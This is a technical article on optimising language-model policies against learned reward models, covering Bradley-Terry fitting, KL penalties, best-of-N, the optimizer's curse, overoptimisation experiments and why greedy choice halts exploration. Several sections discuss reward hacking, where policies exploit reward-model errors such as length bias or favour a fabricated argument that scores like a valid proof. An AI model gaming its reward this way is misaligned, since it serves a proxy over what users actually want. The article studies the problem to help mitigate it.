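# Exploration and pessimism in policies optimised against learned reward models

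## Learned reward models, policies and greedy choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers therefore collect many such choices, use them to fit a reward model that scores any response, and adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

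The reward model's scores are estimates based on a limited number of comparisons. Some are too high, so training pushes the policy towards responses that people would not prefer. Others are too low, so the policy stops producing those responses and people never make the new judgements that would correct the scores. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but some of them conflict, because one school treats uncertainty about a score as a reason for caution and another treats it as a reason to try the response.

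### From comparisons to scores

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of many prompts. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In the last stage, OpenAI trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score every response.

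Labellers are asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people find it hard to give consistent fine-grained marks, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They also found in synthetic tests that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Comparisons are still noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a single label is closer to one person's opinion than to a measurement of quality.

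The usual way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden value r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their values:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal values, people choose each one half the time. When the values differ by 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

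Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice developers minimise the loss

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all labelled pairs, where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum behind this average. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Large confident mistakes therefore dominate the fit.

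Developers normally build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This design was still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade* described a reward model that starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model and learns from human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. In that work, one pass through the data worked better than longer training. Because a reward model works from learned features of the text, it will score any response, but its scores for kinds of response that no labeller compared are extrapolations.

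Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant c to the score of every response multiplies each exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula by e^c, which cancels, so the predicted choices stay the same. Developers therefore choose the constant by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted the InstructGPT scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant for each prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity does no harm when the policy is optimised.

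A more questionable assumption is that one hidden value explains everyone's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted rewards. Some theorists drop the hidden value and directly model the probability that one response in a pair is preferred to the other. For most questions about exploration and pessimism, it is enough to assume that each response has a single true value, meaning how good it is by the standard the feedback is meant to reveal, and that the reward model produces an estimate of that value, written r̂.

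### From scores to a policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest possible score. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why developers hold back: the score is a proxy for what users want, and too much optimisation against a proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse", a pattern known as overoptimisation. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

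(average r̂(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, and a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Many theoretical papers write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

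This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum Z over all responses gives the probabilities of the solution, π*. For any policy π, the objective can be rearranged as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the policy that maximises the objective.

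Under this formula, the odds of one response over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(gap in r̂ / β). A one-point lead in r̂ multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Any response that the reference policy can produce still has a nonzero probability, though it may be too small for the response to appear in practice.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers approximate the solution instead. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, which samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of the better ones in small steps. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, rearranges the formula so that the ratio between the policy and the reference policy serves as the reward. Developers can then train on the comparisons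 without fitting a separate reward model.

Best-of-N selection is a second way to optimise against a reward model. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this does not change the underlying model. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses.

Drawing more candidates acts much like lowering β, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the effect. Suppose no two responses get the same score. Let F be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-N returns y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. The paper also proves that log N − (N − 1)/N, often stated as the exact KL divergence from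 the reference policy, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is modest, about 3.6 for N = 100, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true quality of the selected response can fall once N passes a critical point.

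### Two meanings of "greedy"

Researchers use the word "greedy" for two different procedures, and results about one do not carry over to the other.

The older usage of "greedy" comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for that option. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analyse a greedy algorithm, which fits an estimate to all the data so far and then takes the option with the highest estimated reward, with no deliberate exploration. For a given prompt and set of estimates, greedy choice always returns the same response.

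Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "greedy" differently in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner plugs the current estimate into the KL-penalised solution above and samples a response from the resulting policy. This sampling is greedy in that it uses the estimate "as is", with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty, but it still gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, warns that "greedy" does not mean picking responses deterministically.

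As β shrinks towards zero, greedy sampling puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response and so approaches greedy choice. Best-of-N does the same as N grows, but only among the responses that the reference policy can produce. At ordinary settings, greedy sampling and greedy choice differ greatly, because a learner that samples at random will sometimes try a response with a poor score and may learn that the score was wrong.

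### Offline and online learning

Whether anyone learns that a score was wrong also depends on where the labels come from. In offline learning, the developer has a fixed set of comparisons, fits the reward model once and optimises the policy against it. In online learning, labellers judge the policy's own responses. The online algorithm of Wu and colleagues is a simple example. In each round, the current policy and the reference policy each respond to a prompt, and a labeller picks the better response. The learner then refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and computes a new policy, which supplies a response in the next round.

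Updating a large language model after every label would be impractical, so practical versions work in batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this iterative RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had tried a version years earlier. They retrained their reward model 19 times during policy training, using fresh comparisons of the policy's latest output. They then compared this online policy with an offline one, whose reward model had seen only the original model's responses. On summarising Reddit posts, people preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy was often inaccurate. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, the two performed about equally well. The need for new labels seems to depend on how far the task takes the policy from text that people have already judged.

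Researchers use "online" and "offline" differently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts ordinary RLHF as online because the reward model scores new responses during training, but notes that other researchers call the same set-up offline if the reward model stays fixed. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) is online by the first definition and offline by the second, because its policy generates new responses throughout but an existing open reward model supplies all the scores. The second definition is more relevant to correcting errors, since without new human labels nothing in the training loop will reveal that the reward model overrates some kind of response. This risk is practical, as *Rufus-Air* also describes Bradley-Terry scores as noisy and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

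### A running example

A case with one prompt and three possible responses is small enough to work through by hand.

| Response | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.4 ± 1.3 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |

The learner has access only to the last column. The ± gives a 95% interval based on the labels so far, and each of the three intervals contains the true value. The scale's zero point is set by convention, so only differences between values are meaningful.

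People have compared A with other responses very often, so its estimate is accurate. They have compared B and C only about ten times each, which is few enough for luck to matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B should beat A 31% of the time, but it will win six or more of ten comparisons about one time in 18. Six wins out of ten give the estimate in the table, 1.4 with a range of about 1.3 either way. C has been unlucky, since it should beat A 65% of the time but has won fewer than half of its comparisons. So B is overrated and C, the best of the three, is underrated.

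Greedy choice returns B, the worst response. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, best-of-N with N = 4 returns B 80% of the time and C about 1% of the time. Greedy sampling also favours B, to a degree that depends on β.

More data would expose both errors. In this example, testing a response means comparing it with A many times. A is a good reference because its value is already well known and comparisons measure only differences in value. The statistical information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the response beats A. This is a special case of the formula that Liu and colleagues give. The information is highest when p is near one half, as it roughly is for both B and C. A hundred comparisons would narrow either range to about ±0.4, enough to place B below A and C above it in most cases. Matching the precision of A's estimate would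 take around 1,700 comparisons.

Whether such tests ever happen depends on how the learner gets its labels. If it gets no new ones, how should a policy choose among A, B and C when the highest estimate may just have the largest error? If it gets new labels only for responses the policy produces, will anyone compare C with A again?

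## Why the chosen response tends to be overrated

In the running example, greedy choice selects B, whose score is 1.2 points too high. That error does harm only because the learner picks the response with the highest score. A response can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and usually both contribute.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It appears even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that each one is right on average before anybody compares them. The proof is short. Let μ be the true value of an option and V its estimate. Write b for the option that is truly best and k for the one with the highest estimate. Then V_k is at least as high as V_b, because k has the highest estimate, and μ_k is no higher than μ_b, because b is the best. Subtracting gives

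V_k − μ_k ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is b. The left-hand side, which is the error in the winner's estimate, therefore averages zero or more, and strictly more than zero if errors sometimes lift another option above b.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when all N options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The chosen option's estimate is then the largest of N random draws.

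| Options compared | Average error in the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

For large N the multiplier grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation is poor for small N. With four options it gives 1.67, while the true figure is 1.03.

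The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, though the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with σ = 1 and corrected their published figures in 2007. The estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 when the options are equally good, by 0.54 (first published as 0.22) when their true values are one unit apart, and by 0.07 when they are three units apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 98%.

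A choice can be good even when its estimated value is inflated. If a thousand options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate looks 3.24σ better than it is, but choosing it is no worse than choosing any other. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the forecast of how well the decision will turn out, and not necessarily the decision itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related point about randomised experiments, that someone who cares only about regret needs to pick the right option but doesn't need an accurate estimate of its value.

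Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose one well-measured option is worth 1, and a hundred barely measured ones are worth 0, each with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among the hundred will be about 2.5, so that option will almost always be chosen over the better one. The situation is similar for language models, because people have judged a few kinds of response thoroughly and most kinds hardly at all.

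### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. The decision-maker starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates, and the decision-maker then ranks options by their posterior means, the average true values given everything observed. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate V has normal error with standard deviation σ, then

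posterior mean = m + h(V − m), where h = s²/(s² + σ²)

The formula pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls noisy estimates hardest. If the prior is right, this removes the bias completely. A posterior mean is the average true value over all cases in which the same data would have appeared, so it stays correct whichever option the decision-maker picks after looking at the data, and however many options there are.

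A wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose N options have the same noise σ, and the decision-maker uses a prior mean m′ and a shrinkage factor h′ in place of the correct m and h. The winner's estimate is then too high, on average, by

(h′ − h) · √(s² + σ²) · κ + (1 − h′)(m′ − m)

where κ is the multiplier from the table. Take 100 options with s = σ = 1. Without shrinkage the winner's estimate is 1.77 too high. The correct prior brings this to zero, but a prior with twice the correct standard deviation still leaves an error of 1.06. Too narrow a prior has the opposite effect and makes the winner look worse than it is.

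The running example is just as sensitive to the prior. A 95% interval of ±1.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66. With a prior centred on 0.93, the average of the three estimates, and a standard deviation of 0.6, the posterior means are 1.00 for A, 1.14 for B and 0.69 for C. B is less inflated but still ranks first. If the prior is centred on 0.5 instead, B drops to 0.91 and A ranks first. C, the best response, stays last either way, because shrinkage only partly corrects an underrated response.

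Hu and Tang tested the idea on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the system scored four rewrites on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Using a prior from a separate pilot run, they predicted how much the first round's measured gains would exceed the real ones. With 16 test items, the average excess was 9.1 percentage points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, it was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 items, it was 0.1 against a predicted 1.3. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On one classification task with 16 items, the excess was 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0.

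That pilot worked because Hu and Tang could score each rewrite on 600 further questions with known answers. Nobody has known answers for how helpful an arbitrary response is, so the right prior for a reward model is much harder to find.

### Three sources of error

So far we have assumed that the errors are random and unbiased. A reward model's scores can also be wrong for two other reasons, and more data helps with some of the three causes more than others.

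Random estimation error comes from having few labels, each noisy. The learner misjudges B because of this error. It averages out as labels accumulate, with the uncertainty shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

When coverage is poor, the labelled responses differ from those the policy later produces, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Labelling the policy's own output helps much faster than adding labels from the original source, because few of those fall on the new kinds of response. Optimisation worsens coverage as it proceeds, since it moves the policy away from the responses people judged.

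Collecting more labels does not remove systematic error. Some of this error comes from the feedback. If labellers reliably prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, a reward model trained on a million of their choices will learn that preference very precisely. Lambert writes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compressing many human aims into one score, which can be the same for a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The rest of the error comes from the reward model's own limits. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward model generally cannot represent the function behind people's judgements.

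Limits of this kind can produce a severe winner's curse even when the data contain no noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a model to such data from randomly assigned treatments. The model is accurate on average and passes the usual checks, including sample splitting, which keeps separate data for evaluation. But it has the wrong shape, and its predictions are worst for the treatment it ranks highest. It predicts an outcome for that treatment comparable to the best achievable one, when the real outcome is zero.

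### Low training error can go with high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. This average can be small even when the model greatly overrates a rare kind of response, and optimisation will favour that kind. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, and one worthless kind of response makes up 0.5% of the data. A reward model that scores this kind at 1.01 and everything else perfectly has an average error of only about 0.005, but greedy choice returns the worthless kind every time.

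In a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch. They measure regret as the value lost relative to the best policy, divided by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe, for given tolerances ε and L, if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to an optimised policy with regret below L.

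One of their theorems shows that if the data distribution gives every possible response some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. But the ε that guarantees safety is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and they prove that this bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of √2. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, most extremely improbable, so no realistic amount of training would reach the required accuracy.

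The converse result fixes ε in advance. A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy with regret of at least L uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. The proof generalises the example above by raising the true reward function's values on those responses until the bad policy becomes optimal. In some problems every distribution is unsafe. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no responses in common, the data cannot give each of them more than ε, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. With ε at 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would be enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful text with a cat emoji in place of every space, a style that labellers are unlikely to have seen.

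A similar result has been proved for ordinary RLHF, with labels on the reference policy's responses and a KL penalty during optimisation. Here the reward model's error is measured on its predicted choice probabilities. A response that rarely appears in the data adds little to the average error, however high its score, and a high enough score will outweigh any fixed penalty.

These worst-case theorems establish that a harmful reward model with low training error exists, but they do not establish how likely training is to find it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. Experiments are needed to measure how often optimisation goes wrong in practice.

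### The first measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiments at OpenAI, using models of the GPT-3 generation, and reported them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the response with the higher score from this "gold" model as the better one in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

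The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The fitted best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

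Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. They calculated KL for best-of-N with a separate formula, which Beirami and colleagues later showed to be only an upper bound, so the horizontal scale is approximate.

The optimizer's curse explains part of the pattern. The highest of N normally distributed scores grows like √(2 ln N), and the KL formula grows like ln N, so the estimated reward should rise roughly in proportion to d, as it did in the experiments. If the only error were independent normal noise, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, gaining a fraction h of the estimated increase, where h is the factor in the shrinkage formula. Optimisation would then improve the gold score less than estimated but would never lower it. The downturn must therefore have another cause,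 such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

Gao and colleagues think the second of these is mainly responsible, though they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not vary coverage directly. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even where extra length has stopped helping.

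With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons or a larger reward model gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The size of the policy hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between estimated and gold scores.

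Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose that the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

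σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term again comes from picking the highest of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The form also suggests that the KL divergence should grow only as fast as log(pM), because moving further from the reference policy risks overoptimisation with no prospect of a larger gain.

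### Direct alignment and repeated rounds

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), can also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Under weak penalties, the policies often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Quality fell most for the smallest model, and little or not at all for the largest one trained with IPO.

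Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially Gao's best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump but don't determine its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues blame poor coverage, and illustrate it with three possible responses. Two labellers compare the first two and disagree, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two have equal probability, so a policy that always gives the third response achieves the same loss as one that splits its probability between the first two. In their main experiments, DPO and SLiC policies that predicted people's preferences more accurately did not produce noticeably better summaries. Fluri and colleagues warn about this gap between training error and regret.

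Collecting new labels as the policy changes should improve coverage. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting training over a total distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

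After a single round, pushing the KL divergence beyond about 200 sent the gold score below zero. After four rounds, each starting afresh from the original policy, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best. That result reflects both the larger amount of data available to later reward models and its greater relevance. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 sets of labels also did much better than the first-round model, which had just as many, so much of the benefit must come from labelling more relevant responses.

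The gains from repetition levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every design. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, damage from earlier rounds persisted, and in the third and fourth rounds the average gold score never rose above zero.

### Predicting the effect of a reward-model edit

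Developers who notice that a policy exploits some feature, such as length or headings, usually edit the reward model and train again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show that part of the outcome is predictable before training. The formula for the KL-penalised policy implies that a small change Δr in the reward changes the average amount of a feature f by approximately

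κ · Cov(f, Δr)

Here Cov is the covariance between the feature and the change in reward across responses to the same prompt, and κ is now a constant that reflects how far training has gone. If an edit raises the scores of longer responses, responses will get longer, whether or not the developer meant to reward length. The forecast requires only samples from the current policy and their scores from the old and new reward models.

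They tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters in a set-up from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which calls the gap between the estimated and gold scores "rent". Eight edited reward models raised or lowered the score for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources, and a ninth, the placebo, left these scores unchanged. They trained six starting policies against each reward model, making 54 runs of 200 steps, and fixed every forecast in advance. Responses grew uncontrollably long under two of the edits, so the main analysis covers the other six. For those six, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length.

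A more obvious method, deleting a feature from existing responses and recording how much the reward model's score drops, did worse. Its forecasts explained only 50%, and almost all of the shortfall was in length. For three ordinary upgrades, in which a better reward model replaced the old one, the covariance method explained 66% without refitting.

Forecasts of the gap between estimated and gold scores stopped holding much sooner. Over steps 20 to 30 of training, the predicted ranking of the six edits almost matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the ranking had largely reversed. A developer who tried each edit for 30 steps and kept the best would have chosen badly. The three upgrades, however, kept their predicted order. Exploratory analysis linked the reversal to how far the policy had moved. But in a follow-up test greater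 distance did not lower the gold score, so the cause remains unclear.

### What a gold model leaves out

All these experiments measure true value with another learned model, which has errors of its own. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that researchers accept this because tracking overoptimisation requires repeated scoring throughout training, and human evaluation is expensive and too slow for that. The paper's own attempt at a more realistic test used GPT-4o in place of people.

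When the gold model supplies the labels, they are right by definition, so the experiment contains no systematic error in the feedback. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, since real labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. They also warn that the errors of different reward models may be strongly correlated. If the small model and the gold model both overrate long answers, the experiment counts their shared mistake as real quality. Both problems make the measured gap too small.

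A third problem is that the gold model's scores are extrapolations too where the curves turn down, because the policy has moved far from ordinary text by then. This could bias the results in either direction. The distance at which a curve peaks in one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to when a developer should stop training on human feedback.

The results still show that optimising against a learned copy of a scoring function can make the copy's scores diverge from the original's, even when the original supplied every label without error. Direct evidence from people is more limited. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment points to the same conclusion, but it compared finished policies and did not track how quality changed during optimisation.

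## How greedy choice stops exploration

New labels tend to correct an overrated response, but an underrated one can stay underrated indefinitely. The difference is sharpest under greedy choice.

Greedy choice tries only the response that currently looks best, and the learner gets new labels only on responses it tries. An estimate changes only when the learner gets labels that bear on it. If the top-ranked response is overrated, new labels therefore lower its estimate, but an underrated response further down gets no labels, so its estimate stays too low.

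In the running example, suppose people compare whatever the learner picks with A, in batches of a few hundred. The learner starts with B, which has the highest estimate, 1.4. The first batch lowers that estimate to about 0.2, B's true value, so A now has the highest estimate, 1.0. From then on the learner picks A every time. Comparing A with itself provides no information, so C's estimate stays at 0.4 and the learner never tries it, although its true value is 1.6. Each response is then worth 0.6 less than the best available, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

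The learner never tries C because C's estimated value is below the true value of the response the learner settles on. If the estimate had been 1.1, which is still 0.5 too low, the learner would have tried C as soon as B's estimate fell.

If the labels arrive one at a time, greedy choice doesn't even produce an accurate estimate of B. B starts with six wins and four losses against A, and the learner stops choosing B once B's losses outnumber its wins, which takes about eight more comparisons on average. The learner's estimate of B then stays a little below 1.0.

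### How often a learner drops the better option

Suppose a known option succeeds half the time and a new option succeeds 70% of the time. The learner doesn't know the new option's success rate, and permanently drops the option once its failures outnumber its successes. We can calculate exactly the probability h that the learner drops the new option.

With probability 0.3 the first trial fails, and the learner drops the option at once. With probability 0.7 the first trial succeeds, which puts the option one success ahead. Failures must then draw level and afterwards go one ahead, and each of these steps has probability h. So

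h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

The solutions are h = 1 and h = 3/7. The option's successes exceed its failures by an average of 0.4 per trial, so its lead can keep growing, which rules out h = 1. The learner therefore permanently stops choosing the better option with probability 3/7, or about 43%.

If the new option's true success rate is 30%, the equation becomes h = 0.7 + 0.3h², with solutions 1 and 7/3. A probability can't exceed 1, so h = 1 and the learner is certain to drop the option, after 2.5 trials on average. The learner loses half a success in total, on average, by trying the bad option, but 0.2 successes in every later round if it drops the good one.

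Seven in ten wrong rejections happen right after the first trial. Once the good option is two successes ahead, the learner has only an 8% chance of ever dropping it.

For any option that beats the known one more than half the time, h is the probability of losing divided by the probability of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this ratio equals exp(−g), where g is the gap in true value. A learner that began comparing C with A from scratch, one label at a time, would drop C for ever 55% of the time. Greedy choice is more likely to miss small improvements than large ones. The same learner would drop a response 90% of the time if it were only 0.1 better than A, but only 5% of the time if it were 3 points better.

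Trying every option several times before turning greedy gives limited protection against losing the better option. With two options and too few initial trials to tell them apart reliably, the probability of losing the better one is at least proportional to the difference in their values, a result that the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets as an exercise. This bound is much larger than the chance that all the better option's initial trials fail, which shrinks exponentially as the trials increase.

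### Incomplete learning and the hot stove effect

Economists studied this problem long before reward models existed. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. He showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never discover the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Unlike a greedy seller, this one considers future profits, but it values them less than present ones, so a further experiment can cost more than it is worth. Economists call the outcome incomplete learning.

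Harrison and colleagues then examined a greedy seller, who knows that one of two demand curves is correct and always charges the price with the highest expected profit under current beliefs. In one of their examples, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case, so sales there don't show which curve is correct. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds expects the most profit at a price of 1, so the seller charges it, learns nothing and never changes it. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 6% to 8% of the attainable profit. Harrison and colleagues also describe two modified policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive. Their proofs depend on keeping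 prices away from the uninformative one.

In organisation theory the same mechanism is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and novelty merely because they repeat what has worked. The bias is strongest against risky options because their first results are more likely to be poor. Suppose two new options are each worth 0.5 on average, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the familiar alternative is worth 0. The first trial will look worse than the alternative 16% of the time for the less variable option and 40% of the time for the other. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but Denrell and March warn that it also makes the learner keep poor options for longer.

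Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner only samples an option less often after poor results, rather than abandoning it completely. Language model training is closer to this case, because it lowers the probability of a response but seldom makes it exactly zero.

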